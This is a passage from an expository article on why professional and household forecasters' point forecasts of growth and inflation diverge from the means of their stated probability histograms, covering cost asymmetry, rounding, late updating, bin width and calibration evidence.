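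In the 2008 study, Clements did separate point forecasts above the bounds on the histogram mean from those below them. In first-quarter surveys, the median variance of the histograms was 1.02 when the growth forecast was above the bounds, 0.76 when it was below them and 0.66 when it was inside. For inflation, it was 0.78 when the forecast was below the bounds and 0.43 otherwise. Histograms therefore tended to be widest when the point forecast was on the favourable side of the bounds.

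This fits unequal costs, but it also fits skewed beliefs, because a long tail of bad outcomes both widens a histogram and pulls its mean away from its mode. Repeating the comparison with only symmetric histograms would help separate the two explanations.

Engelberg and colleagues also followed individual forecasters through time. The table shows how often a person's later forecast was on the favourable side of the bounds on the mean, given where their earlier forecast had been.

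| Later survey | Growth: earlier forecast above | Growth: earlier forecast inside | Inflation: earlier forecast below | Inflation: earlier forecast inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter | 24.8% | 8.5% | 32.7% | 9.6% |
| One year later | 20.7% | 8.2% | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Two years later | 21.9% | 8.5% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Three years later | 25.8% | 7.3% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The next-quarter figures are the hardest to interpret. Three out of four pairs of consecutive surveys concern the same calendar year, so a forecaster who did not update an old histogram could repeat the same mismatch. Surveys a year apart concern different calendar years. For growth, a forecaster who was above the bounds is still two and a half times as likely to be above them a year later as one who was inside. The ratio is even higher after three years, but it is based on only 62 pairs, of which about 16 were repeats.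 For inflation, most of the persistence disappears within a year.

Some forecasters have a lasting tendency to give high growth forecasts, but they don't do so every time. Even after a forecast above the bounds, about three-quarters of the same forecasters' later growth forecasts were inside them. Clements similarly found that the inconsistencies don't come from just a few forecasters who repeat them.

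The percentiles also suggest that forecasters don't have different but fixed cost ratios. If they did, each would keep reporting roughly the same percentile, and the correlation between a person's percentiles in two surveys would be high. For growth, it was 0.26 from one quarter to the next and 0.08 after a year. For inflation, it was 0.22 and 0.05. Rounding and coarse bins would lower these correlations, but probably not enough to explain such low values.

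Reporting the mode could account for most of the imbalance in growth forecasts for the following year, which leaves little for favourable reporting to explain. It accounts for less of the imbalance in inflation forecasts, so favourable reporting is a more plausible explanation there. But a fixed preference for low inflation figures doesn't fit 2014 to 2019, when the usual imbalance disappeared at the longest horizon. Forecasters might have seen higher inflation as good news in those years, since inflation was mostly below the Federal Reserve's 2% target, but this is speculation.

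### Why Clements rejects unequal costs

Clements tested the explanation more directly, with a regression and a comparison of accuracy. The regression relies on a result by Patton and Timmermann. If costs depend only on the forecast error and the distribution keeps the same shape, the best forecast is

x = μ + φσ

where φ is a constant that depends on the costs and the shape. The gap should then vary with the standard deviation of the forecaster's distribution and with nothing else that the forecaster knows. *Internal consistency of survey respondents' forecasts*, an earlier paper by Clements, had examined forecasters one at a time. The 2008 study pooled them, using growth forecasts from 1981 to 2006 and inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2006.

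Besides the standard deviation, Clements included the latest quarterly figure for growth or inflation. These are the estimates for first-quarter surveys, with signs reversed to match the definition of the gap used here and standard errors in brackets:

| | Change in gap per extra point of standard deviation | Change in gap per extra point of latest growth or inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | +0.17 (0.12) | +0.07 (0.02) |
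| Inflation | −0.45 (0.12) | +0.05 (0.01) |

As expected, greater uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation, goes with higher growth forecasts and lower inflation forecasts relative to the mean, but the growth estimate is not distinguishable from zero. The inflation estimate is clearer, although it falls to −0.30 with a standard error of 0.19 when each forecaster can have a different coefficient.

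Clements also tried a version that avoids calculating a mean and checks only whether the point forecast was on the favourable side of the bounds. In this version, the standard deviation mattered for both variables in first-quarter surveys. When a growth histogram's standard deviation was half a point larger, the odds that the point forecast was above the bounds were about 2.5 times as high.

The last column of the table is evidence against unequal costs as the explanation. After a quarter of strong growth, point forecasts for growth are further above the histogram mean, even for the same standard deviation. A forecaster with a fixed cost function has no reason to do this. The coefficient for inflation is also positive, so high recent inflation makes point forecasts less favourable. Both results are what one would expect if forecasters adjust their point forecasts to recent data more fully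 than their histograms, and neither looks like a constant wish to give good news.

The regression counts only against the combination of a fixed cost function and beliefs of a fixed shape. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when beliefs are not normal, the best shift can depend on skew and other features of the distribution as well as its variance. If lower skew becomes more common after strong growth, the latest growth figure could be a proxy for skew. The cost ratio might also change with the state of the economy.

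For the accuracy test, suppose B's histogram is correct and B raises the point forecast because of unequal costs of error. The expected squared error is then 1.2 for the histogram mean and 1.2 + 0.7² = 1.69 for the point forecast. If forecasters shade their point forecasts, those forecasts should therefore have a larger expected squared error than their histogram means.

Clements found the opposite. From 1992 to 2006, the average squared error for growth was 0.39 for point forecasts and 0.55 for histogram means. In the 267 cases where the point forecast was above the bounds, the errors were 0.61 for the point forecasts and 1.31 for the histogram means. Clements then favoured the histograms by choosing, with hindsight, the mean within the bounds closest to the outcome, but their error was still 0.60, almost the same as the point forecasts'.

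Clements concludes that the histograms were too pessimistic, rather than that the point forecasts were too optimistic. This is the stronger of the two objections, but the 267 forecasts concern at most 15 annual growth figures, and the only recession in that period was the mild one of 2001. Forecasters who rightly saw a 10% chance of a severe recession would have looked too pessimistic over those years. The earlier paper's comparison of accuracy was also less clear-cut, although it compared consistent point forecasts with inconsistent ones, rather than each person's point forecast with their histogram.

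Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a related study that used only forecasts and outcomes. It found that macroeconomic forecasters' reports corresponded to an expectile with a level of about 0.4. An expectile is the best forecast when squared errors above and below it are weighted differently, and a level of 0.5 gives the mean. The 0.4 expectile is below the mean, so these forecasters behaved as if overprediction was the worse error. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to shade growth forecasts upwards.

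### When there is no histogram

Many forecasters publish only a point forecast, so the analyst has to work from their record. That record can't identify a loss function, but it can help to identify the statistic.

The same point forecasts can match more than one statistic of the forecaster's distribution. In a simulation by Schmidt and colleagues, a series of forecasts was both the 40th percentile and the expectile at level 0.35. All the distributions were normal, so no amount of data could separate the two descriptions. B's point forecast of 3.2% is likewise both the 74th percentile and the expectile at level 0.82. The percentile implies that underprediction costs 2.8 times as much as overprediction, while the expectile implies that squared underpredictions have 4.6 times the weight of squared overpredictions. An analyst who reports a cost ratio should therefore say which kind of cost it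 refers to.

The method that Schmidt and colleagues propose for percentiles works roughly as follows:

1. Record whether each outcome was at or below the forecast (1) or above it (0).
2. Assume that the forecaster reports a percentile with level τ, which may be constant or may depend on something known at the time. The usual choice is τ = Φ(θ₀ + θ₁x), where x is the forecast itself and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution.
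3. Choose instruments, meaning facts that the forecaster knew when forecasting, such as the latest outcome and the forecast.
4. If the assumption is right, the difference between the 1 or 0 and τ averages zero and is unrelated to every instrument. Find the values of θ₀ and θ₁ that come closest to achieving this.
5. If there are more instruments than parameters, test whether the remaining relationships are too strong to be chance. If they are, no percentile of the assumed form explains the forecasts.

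They applied this to the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth one quarter ahead, using 176 observations from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made near the end of the previous quarter were consistent with a constant percentile, estimated as the 59th with a standard error of 4 points. If unequal linear costs were the reason, underprediction would cost about 1.4 times as much as overprediction of the same size.

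A constant percentile fitted less well for forecasts made around the middle of the previous quarter (p = 0.05), while a percentile that changed with the forecast fitted well (p = 0.49). The estimates, θ₀ = −0.10 and θ₁ = 0.11, imply that a forecast of zero growth would be the 46th percentile, one of 3% the 59th and one of 6% the 71st. The estimates are too imprecise to say much about forecasts of negative growth.

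A point forecast above the 50th percentile doesn't establish unequal costs of error, though. In the six-bin example, the mode of 2.5% is between the 62nd and 63rd percentiles. Over a long record, a forecaster who always reported the mode of beliefs like those would look like someone more averse to underpredicting than to overpredicting.

Conversely, the test by Dimitriadis and colleagues can't identify a forecaster who deliberately reports a high percentile. It also works only when outcomes are skewed. For forecasts of the dollar–euro exchange rate, it could not reject any of the three statistics or any mixture of them.

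The method also assumes that forecasters use their information well, and its results depend on the choice of instruments. In simulations with 100 observations, the test rejected one wrong model 68% of the time when the forecast was among the instruments. Without the forecast, the rate fell to 11%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. Few individual forecasters have even a 100-quarter record. If histograms are available, it is far easier to calculate the percentile of each point forecast directly and see whether it stays stable as the skew changes.

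### Optimism, reputation and herding

Forecasters may also care about how their forecasts benefit them. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, model three such motives: a reputation for being well informed, competition to be the most accurate, and bias. Only some of these would produce growth forecasts that are too high on average.

An expert's sincere optimism about growth produces no gap between the point forecast and the mean of the histogram if it raises both equally. A gap appears only when the optimism, or an employer's wish for a cheerful headline, raises the point forecast more. A larger effect on the point forecast is plausible because clients and journalists usually see that number and rarely see the histogram.

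Herding means moving a forecast towards the consensus, and some forecasters do the opposite and exaggerate their differences to stand out. A simple way to describe both is

gap = w × (consensus − own mean)

where w is positive for herding and negative for exaggeration. Forecasters with means below the consensus and those with means above it then have gaps of opposite signs, which tend to cancel across the panel. Herding could still explain B. If B moves halfway to the consensus, the consensus would have to be 3.9%, and if B simply copies it, 3.2%. It could also spread a gap from one forecaster to another. If most of the panel report the modes of distributions with lower skew, the consensus will be above the average of their means, and someone with symmetric beliefs who follows it will have a positive gap too.

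An analyst can test for this by comparing each gap with the distance between the forecaster's mean and the last published consensus. Forecasters cannot have seen the current consensus when they replied, because it comes out only after everyone has responded.

Reputation appears to matter when forecasters publish under their own names. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Radical forecasts can be too low or too high, so this is evidence of exaggeration, not of a preference for good news.

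The US SPF publishes individual answers without names, which should weaken such motives. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* makes this point and contrasts the survey with Lamont's named forecasters. Engelberg and colleagues also doubt that strategy or herding explains their results, since panelists apparently don't know each other's forecasts when they reply, and nobody identifies them afterwards.

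But anonymity protects only the answer given to the survey, and Clements points out that respondents probably send the survey the same forecasts they publish elsewhere. An economist at a bank who has already told clients to expect 3.2% is unlikely to work out a new figure for the Philadelphia Fed. The histogram may be the only answer that respondents produce for the survey, and so the only one that anonymity frees from outside pressure.

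Gemmi and Valchev provide some support for this concern. They find that individual forecasters in professional surveys overreact to private information and underreact to public information, but that forecasts made without strategic incentives don't show this pattern. They attribute the pattern to a desire to stand out. As with Lamont's results, this would produce gaps in both directions, so it better explains individual cases like B than a panel that leans one way.

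A survey could test B's case by asking first for the published forecast, as in question 5 of the model questionnaire, and then privately for the growth rate B considers equally likely to turn out too high or too low. If B answers 3.2% and then 2.5%, B's beliefs are symmetric and the published figure serves some other purpose. If B answers 3.2% to both, the second answer contradicts the histogram, and neither unequal costs nor reputation is a convincing explanation.

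## Checking for rounding, late updating and task difficulty

A gap can also come from a mistake in one of the two answers. Forecaster A, whose point forecast of 2.5% is 0.6 points above the midpoint mean, may have rounded the probabilities, failed to update the histogram, or found the task too hard to do carefully. An analyst can check for each of these. Such mistakes can usually move the gap in either direction, so they explain an individual gap better than a whole panel's tendency to forecast growth above the mean.

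### Rounding

A's probabilities (5%, 15%, 25%, 45% and 10%) are all multiples of five, so A may have rounded them from something like 3%, 14%, 25%, 46% and 12%.

To check whether rounding could have created the gap, we replace each probability with the range of values that round to it and find the highest mean those ranges allow. We start with every probability at the bottom of its range. A's probabilities then add up to 87.5%, which leaves 12.5% to distribute. We add to the highest growth bin until it reaches the top of its range, then move down to the next bin, and continue until the 12.5% is used up. Working upwards from the lowest bin instead gives the lowest mean.

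| Growth | Reported | Range | Highest mean | Lowest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% to 0% | 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 0% to 1% | 15% | 12.5% to 17.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 1% to 2% | 25% | 22.5% to 27.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 2% to 3% | 45% | 42.5% to 47.5% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% to 4% | 10% | 7.5% to 12.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Midpoint mean | 1.9% | | 2.05% | 1.75% |
| Gap | 0.6 | | 0.45 | 0.75 |

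If each bin's probability is at its midpoint, no possible rounding of these five numbers can close A's gap. If the probability can lie anywhere within the bins, rounding raises the upper bound on A's mean from 2.4% to 2.55%, so the mean could just reach 2.5%. But that would require nearly all the rounding errors to go the same way and nearly all the probability to be at the upper edges of the bins. Unrelated rounding errors typically move A's mean by only about 0.05 points.

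The ranges should be wider for someone who rounds to tens. Forecaster B's probabilities were 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, so each could be off by up to five points. The highest possible midpoint mean is then 2.8%, and B's gap of 0.7 could be as small as 0.4. One histogram gives little evidence of how a person rounds, and Manski and Molinari suggest using all of that person's answers.

A reported 0% may also be rounded. If A believes there is a 2% chance of growth around −5.5% but writes 0% and adds the 2% to the bin with the highest probability, A's true mean is 0.16 points lower than the histogram's. The rounding hides part of the tail and makes the gap look too small.

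Most professional forecasters round their probabilities. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, examined histograms from the US SPF and the ECB SPF between 1999 and 2017. In 74% to 79% of them, most of the probabilities were multiples of five. Forecasters who rounded heavily also tended to use fewer bins and give narrower histograms. Glas and Hartmann think this is probably because these forecasters rely on judgement, while the others use formal models. A narrow histogram has little room for a long tail, so rounding may conceal skew more often than it creates it.

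Rounding is less of a problem in point forecasts than in stated probabilities. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, found that among US SPF forecasts of consumer price inflation and unemployment given to one decimal place, multiples of 0.5 were not much more common than the 20% expected by chance. More than half of the probabilities that GDP would fall in the current quarter were multiples of ten. Forecasters who rounded these probabilities more were less accurate. In simulations, the rounding itself had only a minor effect on accuracy, so the more likely explanation is that weaker forecasters round more.

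Households round their probabilities far more. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, studied the inflation histograms of 2,972 German households from July 2024. 92% of the households used only multiples of five, and 71% used only multiples of ten. The survey then asked people why they had given round numbers, and 2,174 answered:

- 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations.
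- 24% wanted to simplify their answer.
- 14% were uncertain about it.

If the largest group described itself accurately, its members had nothing to round, and the ranges in the table above are wider than necessary for them. The people who cited uncertainty did not give wider histograms than everyone else.

If rounding caused most of the gaps between point forecasts and stated distributions, the gaps should be rarer among forecasters who give unrounded probabilities such as 17% or 23%. An analyst can test this by comparing these forecasters with the ones who round. In the 2025 study, Clements concludes from earlier work on the US SPF that rounding does not explain the gaps.

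### Late updating

Suppose that three months ago A gave the same histogram and a point forecast of 1.9%, equal to the histogram's mean. After good economic data arrived, A raised the point forecast to 2.5% but copied the old probabilities. A's gap of 0.6 points would then come entirely from the revision to the point forecast.

Forecasters may plausibly update their histograms later than their point forecasts, because histograms take more work. The point forecast would then be above the histogram mean after an upward revision and below it after a downward one. Late updating could therefore explain why growth forecasts tend to be too high relative to the mean only if forecasters revised them up more often than down. For inflation, the revisions would have to be mostly downward. Clements suggests that this could have happened if memories of the 1970s kept some forecasters' long-run inflation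 expectations too high.

To measure how much a forecaster changed a histogram, Clements uses the Wasserstein distance. It compares the old and new histograms percentile by percentile: the old P10 with the new P10, the old median with the new median, and so on. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference,

W = √( ∫₀¹ [F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t)]² dt )

where F⁻¹(t) and G⁻¹(t) are the values below which a share t of the probability lies in each histogram. If A moved every probability up by one bin, each percentile would rise by one point and the distance would be 1. If A kept the mean but made the histogram twice as wide, the distance would be about 1.1, which is A's original standard deviation. The measure also works when the questionnaire's bins have changed between rounds.

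A distance of zero means that the forecaster submitted the same histogram again. In the US SPF from 1981 to 2019, this happened in 6% to 14% of cases for growth, depending on the horizon, and in 8% to 18% for inflation. Forecasters left both histograms unchanged several times more often than they would have if the two decisions were unrelated. This looks more like inattention than a deliberate choice, although some forecasters may have reconsidered and decided that nothing had changed.

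Clements then sorted the revisions at each horizon into the smallest quarter, the middle half and the largest quarter. The table shows the share of point forecasts inside the bounds on the mean.

| Survey and target year | Small revision | Medium revision | Large revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, second quarter, next year | 79.9% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| Growth, first quarter, same year | 82.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
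| Growth, fourth quarter, same year | 93.7% | 97.3% | 82.4% |
| Inflation, second quarter, next year | 80.0% | 82.0% | 66.7% |
| Inflation, first quarter, same year | 77.3% | 79.4% | 71.8% |
| Inflation, fourth quarter, same year | 87.4% | 90.1% | 82.9% |

The lowest shares of consistent forecasts are all in the column for large revisions. They would be in the column for small revisions if old histograms were the main problem. The evidence against late updating is weaker in the third-quarter inflation surveys, where the share for small revisions was about 10 percentage points lower than for medium ones and no higher than for large ones, so late updating may account for some of the inflation gaps.

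Large revisions and inconsistent answers could both be more common in turbulent times. To allow for this, Clements compared forecasters within the same survey. In forecasts for the current year, each extra point of distance still roughly halved the odds that a forecaster's two answers were consistent.

However, a forecaster who has learned nothing new has no reason to revise, so a small revision doesn't necessarily mean a late one. A more direct test is whether the gap follows changes in the point forecast, and it does. For the current year, forecasters who raised their point forecast by one point more than others had gaps larger by 0.25 points for growth and 0.19 points for inflation. Clements takes this as evidence that the histogram mean reacts less to news than the point forecast does.

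Noise in the point forecast could produce the same result. If A types 2.5% instead of 2.0%, both the revision and the gap rise by half a point. A companion regression, which uses the revision to the histogram mean, helps separate the two explanations. Under late updating, a forecaster who has moved the histogram only part of the way up should still have a positive gap, so larger upward revisions should go with larger gaps, or at least not with smaller ones. In the data they go with smaller gaps, with coefficients of −0.39 for growth and −0.36 for inflation. A good deal of random error in the histogram means would produce negative coefficients like these, because an accidental upward shift in the histogram raises its mean and lowers the gap.

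The timing of the gaps is further evidence against late updating. Growth forecasts are most often above the bounds in first-quarter surveys about the following year. Those surveys are the first in which the US SPF asks for a histogram for that year, so forecasters have no earlier one to leave unchanged. They could, however, reuse the probabilities they gave for a different year.

To check an individual forecaster for late updating, the previous round is enough. If the gap between the point forecast and the histogram was close to zero in that round, and only the point forecast has changed since, late updating is the obvious explanation for the current gap. The gap should then close when the forecaster next revises the histogram.

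### Narrower bins and harder questions

Someone who spreads probability over six bins has more numbers to balance than someone who uses one or two, and so is more likely to give a distribution whose mean doesn't match their point forecast. Inconsistent answers should therefore become more common when a survey divides the same range into more bins.

The US SPF halved the width of its inflation bins to one percentage point in 1992 and again to half a percentage point in 2014. The table, from the 2025 study by Clements, gives the average number of bins that forecasters used and the share of point forecasts outside the bounds on the mean.

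| Survey and target year | 1981–1991: bins / outside | 1992–2013: bins / outside | 2014–2019: bins / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, next year | 3.0 / 22.2% | 3.8 / 18.5% | 4.7 / 28.9% |
| Third quarter, next year | 3.0 / 15.2% | 3.8 / 18.6% | 4.7 / 31.2% |
| First quarter, same year | 3.2 / 22.4% | 4.0 / 21.7% | 4.9 / 29.4% |
| Fourth quarter, same year | 2.2 / 11.8% | 2.8 / 11.3% | 3.7 / 20.6% |

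Inconsistent answers became clearly more common after 2014, but did not consistently increase after 1992. Clements concludes that task difficulty may play a role. Some of the increase after 2014 must come from the stricter test.

The number of bins forecasters used does not fit the difficulty explanation well. Forecasters with a fixed range of inflation in mind would have needed twice as many bins after 2014. In first-quarter surveys about the current year, the average number used rose only from 4.0 to 4.9, so the range covered shrank from about 4 points to about 2.5. Glas and Hartmann suggest that some people fill a fixed number of bins however wide they are, as households did in the experiments on bin formats. For these people, the task hardly became harder, but their histograms and any tails in them became narrower.

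Filling the same number of bins when they are narrower does not by itself make the answers less consistent. Suppose a forecaster always reports the middle of the fullest bin and gives the same probabilities after the bins are halved in width. The gap between the point forecast and the midpoint mean halves, but so does the distance from that mean to the bounds, so the test result is the same. The extra failures are more likely to come from people whose point forecasts don't depend on the questionnaire, perhaps because the forecasts come from a model.

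The Philadelphia Fed changed the bins because the economy had changed, so any before-and-after comparison could also reflect the change in the economy. Clements notes that forecasters should find it easier to describe what they expect when inflation is more stable. This makes the rise in inconsistency after 2014 more surprising, but it doesn't show that the bins caused it. The growth bins did not change in 2014, so they could serve as a comparison. If inconsistent answers became more common for inflation but not for growth among the same forecasters, the narrower inflation bins would be a much more convincing explanation.

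Difficulty alone should produce errors in both directions. The share of next-year inflation forecasts above the bounds jumped after 2014, so confusion looks like a better explanation than a stronger wish to report low inflation.

### Skill and practice among households

If task difficulty matters, it should matter most for people who rarely think in probabilities. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks American households for a point forecast of inflation and a ten-bin histogram. Zhao (2023), in *Internal consistency of household inflation expectations*, found that most households' histograms were centred close to their point forecasts. Consistent answers were more common among people with higher incomes, more education and greater financial literacy.

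About 20% of the answers were inconsistent even under a lenient test, which a point forecast passes if it is within the bounds on the mean, the median or the mode. In more than half of these cases, the point forecast was over 4 percentage points above the bounds. Households therefore often give point forecasts of inflation that are too high for their own histograms. Professionals' point forecasts of inflation are more often too low for theirs, so a wish to report good news can't explain both patterns.

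*Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations* (Comerford, 2022) compared people's histograms with their answers to another question in the same survey, which asks whether there will be inflation or deflation. People with weaker number skills were more likely to give a histogram that contradicted their answer. Some people also write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. This can raise the mean a lot because the first bin in the questionnaire is inflation of 12% or more. Someone who writes 50% there and puts the rest near 3% has a mean of at least 7.5%. If this person's point forecast is 3%, it is at least 4.5 points below the mean, but not because they fear runaway inflation.

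Households' answers become more consistent with practice. Households stay in the New York Fed's survey for up to 12 months, and Mitchell, Shiroff and Braitsch (2024), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, compared their answers from month to month. For inflation one year ahead, the share of consistent answers rose from 50% in a household's first survey to 60% in its third and 69% in its twelfth. For inflation three years ahead, it rose from 50% to 66%. These figures are lower than Zhao's because the test uses only the bounds on the mean.

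The people who stayed for the full year were older and better with numbers, so some of the rise in consistency could have come from others dropping out. Mitchell and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 5,969 households that completed all 12 surveys, and consistency still rose.

Over the 12 surveys, the average point forecast fell by about 2 percentage points, and the histogram means fell by less. Much of the mismatch among new respondents therefore seems to have come from their point forecasts. In the US SPF, however, the histograms look less reliable than the point forecasts, so it's risky to assume that the same answer causes the mismatch in every survey.

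Answers can become more consistent without becoming more informative. With practice, households more often used only one or two bins and rounded their probabilities more. A respondent who learns to put 100% in the bin that contains the point forecast will always pass the test but reveal nothing about skew.

A practice round on a familiar quantity, with the answers discarded, would be worthwhile in a new survey of experts. Everyone in a one-off survey is a first-time respondent, and experts in the subject may have little experience with histograms.

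### Adjusting the histogram to fit the point forecast

Some researchers remove the gap instead of trying to explain it. Zhao (2023), in *Uncertainty of Household Inflation Expectations*, does this with exponential tilting, which changes a distribution as little as possible while giving it a chosen mean. For a histogram with probabilities pₖ at midpoints mₖ, the new probabilities are

qₖ = pₖ exp(λmₖ) / Σ pⱼ exp(λmⱼ)

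The analyst picks the λ that makes the new mean equal to the point forecast. "As little as possible" means with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

For Forecaster A, λ has to be about 0.73. Each bin's probability is then multiplied by about 2.07 times as much as that of the bin below it, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%:

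| Growth | Reported | After tilting |
|---|---|---|
| −1% to 0% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0% to 1% | 15% | 4.3% |
| 1% to 2% | 25% | 14.7% |
| 2% to 3% | 45% | 55.0% |
| 3% to 4% | 10% | 25.3% |
| Midpoint mean | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Zhao wanted a better measure of households' uncertainty about inflation, and argues that people find point forecasts easier to give than histograms. If the tilted histograms are right, measured uncertainty for the survey as a whole was about 8.6% too low without tilting, across about 149,000 responses. Zhao accepts that nobody can prove they are right, because people's true uncertainty can't be observed.

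Tilting assumes that the point forecast is the mean (or the median, in another version) and treats any difference between the forecast and that statistic of the histogram as an error in the histogram. If A was reporting the mode, both answers were correct, and tilting has cut A's stated chance of a recession from 5% to 0.7% for no good reason. The tilted histogram is still negatively skewed, with a third-moment coefficient of −0.84, but it can no longer be used to tell which statistic A reported.

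The size of the adjustment still helps to check whether rounding could explain it. Nobody who rounds to the nearest five would turn 0.7% into 5%, or 25.3% into 10%, so the tilted probabilities can't be what A believed before rounding. Tilting makes most sense for respondents who say their point forecast is a mean and who probably filled in the histogram carelessly.

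## Checking whether the stated probabilities and their skew prove accurate

Forecaster A's histogram gives a 5% chance that growth will be negative. This figure could be wrong in two ways. A may not believe it, perhaps having filled in the lowest bin without much thought, or A may believe it and be mistaken about the economy.

Outcomes test the second possibility directly. If forecasters gave negative growth a 5% chance and it occurred in a quarter of those years, the 5% was a poor forecast, even if it was sincere. Sincerity can be tested only indirectly, by comparing how accurate two answers from the same person are. If A's point forecasts have a consistently lower average squared error than the means of A's histograms, A probably knew something that is missing from the histograms.

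### Where the outcomes fall

To check a whole distribution, an analyst calculates how much probability the forecaster placed below the actual outcome. If growth turns out to be 1.5%, the probability for A is 20% plus half of the 25% in the bin from 1% to 2%, or 32.5%. Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform, z = F(y), where F is the forecaster's running total of probability and y is the outcome.

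If the forecaster is well calibrated, the values of z spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many forecasts. For example, a tenth of the outcomes fall below P10 and half fall below the median. The table shows the share of outcomes that falls in each quarter of the stated distribution when the outcomes follow a normal distribution and the stated distribution has various faults. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

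| Stated distribution | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half as wide as it should be | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Centred half a standard deviation too low | 12% | 19% | 26% | 43% |
| Correct mode and upper half, lower half twice as wide as it should be | 4% | 22% | 36% | 38% |
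| Correct mean and standard deviation, false lower skew | 26% | 28% | 22% | 23% |

The last two rows use the Bank of England's two-piece bell curve, with the lower half twice as wide as the upper. In the fifth row, the forecaster has the most likely outcome right but wrongly adds a long lower tail. This error is easy to see, but it looks much like the error of centring the distribution too low.

Only the skew is wrong in the last row, and the shares are so close to 25% that a test based on them would need more than a thousand independent outcomes to detect the error reliably. The US SPF's question about real growth has had about 45 annual outcomes since 1981. Calibration checks can show that forecasters are overconfident or too gloomy, but they show very little about skew on its own.

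### The record of the two surveys

In the 2012 study, Clements calculated z for every US SPF forecaster with at least ten histograms at the same horizon, using surveys up to the end of 2010. About half of them failed at least one of two tests at the 10% level. At most about 20% would fail by chance alone, and the tests should miss many faults because there are so few outcomes per person.

The histograms were too pessimistic. Growth landed too often in the top quarter of the stated distributions in first-quarter surveys, and inflation landed too often towards the bottom in later-quarter surveys. Clements got similar results by fitting curves and by spreading the probability evenly within bins. He also looked separately at outcomes very close to the edge of a bin, where the choice between these methods hardly matters. If inflation is 3.09% and a bin starts at 3%, for example, the histogram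 gives the stated probability of inflation below 3.09% almost exactly. There were too few such cases to draw a firm conclusion.

At short horizons the histograms were also too wide. Clements notes in the 2025 study that US forecasters have been underconfident about growth and inflation up to a year ahead, and that other researchers found the same for inflation forecasts by the central banks of England, Brazil, Hungary and Sweden. Coarse bins must explain some of this in the US SPF. In fourth-quarter surveys, half of the point forecasts for the current year's growth were within 0.1 points of the outcome. But even if a forecaster puts 100% in a single one-point bin, spreading it evenly across the bin implies only a 20% chance that the outcome is within 0.1 points of the middle.

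By contrast, Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2011), in *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?*, found that European forecasters were clearly overconfident at longer horizons. In ECB SPF histograms for one and two years ahead, forecasters often gave zero probability to what then happened. The paper illustrates this with two respondents' January 2008 forecasts of growth in the third quarter of that year, which turned out to be between 0.0% and 0.4%. One respondent used eight bins and gave that range about 10%. The other used three bins, putting 70% on growth of 1.5% to 1.9% and nothing on the range that occurred.

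Compared with simple benchmarks, the European growth histograms did somewhat better than the inflation histograms, but they did substantially worse two years ahead than one year ahead. The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023 was a harder test. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that the panel's average one-year-ahead forecast peaked at 5.1%, while actual inflation peaked at 10.6%.

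Even a well-calibrated histogram may add nothing to what an analyst could learn from past forecast errors. *Are Macroeconomic Density Forecasts Informative?* compared US SPF histograms with distributions whose uncertainty was set to its past average. The histograms were no better, either for individual forecasters or for the panel's average, even at the shortest horizons, where forecasters should have the greatest advantage.

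Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2022), in *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?*, asked what the histograms add to the point forecasts. They built distributions centred on the panel's average point forecasts, with widths based on past errors, and then tilted them to match the panel's average histogram. Zhao's tilting worked in the other direction, changing households' histograms to fit their point forecasts. Tilting did not consistently improve accuracy. It made the distributions slightly less accurate for inflation but more accurate for growth between 2009 and 2016. The panel's point forecasts for growth at the longest horizons were consistently above the histograms' midpoint means in those data, so tilting may have helped by lowering overly optimistic forecasts of the recovery.

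Forecasters differ in skill, which these averages don't show. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, divided each US forecaster's score by the average score in the same round, so that nobody was penalized for answering in a difficult year. Clements then randomly reassigned the scores among each round's participants 1,000 times to see how good the best forecaster would look if everyone were equally skilled. Some forecasters did better than luck could explain, although earlier work had found no such differences for point forecasts.

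A gap therefore deserves more attention when it comes from someone whose past histograms have been accurate. Such track records are harder to use in practice. In the journal version of their paper, Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2014) also found large differences between individuals, but removing the poor performers did little to improve the panel's average.

### A regression test of skew

A more direct test looks at whether outcomes tend to miss the point forecast on the side that the stated distribution indicates:

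outcome − point forecast = α + β × (stated mean − point forecast) + error

The term in brackets is the gap with its sign reversed. For Forecaster A, it is 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6. If α is zero and β is 1, growth will average 1.9% when A gives these answers, so the distribution fully corrects the point forecast. If β is 0 instead, growth will average 2.5%, and the distribution adds nothing to the point forecast. If β is 0.5, the best forecast is halfway between the two, at 2.2%.

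The slope is closely related to accuracy. If α is fixed at zero, rearranging the squared errors gives

β = 1/2 + (MSE of point forecast − MSE of stated mean) / (2 × average squared gap)

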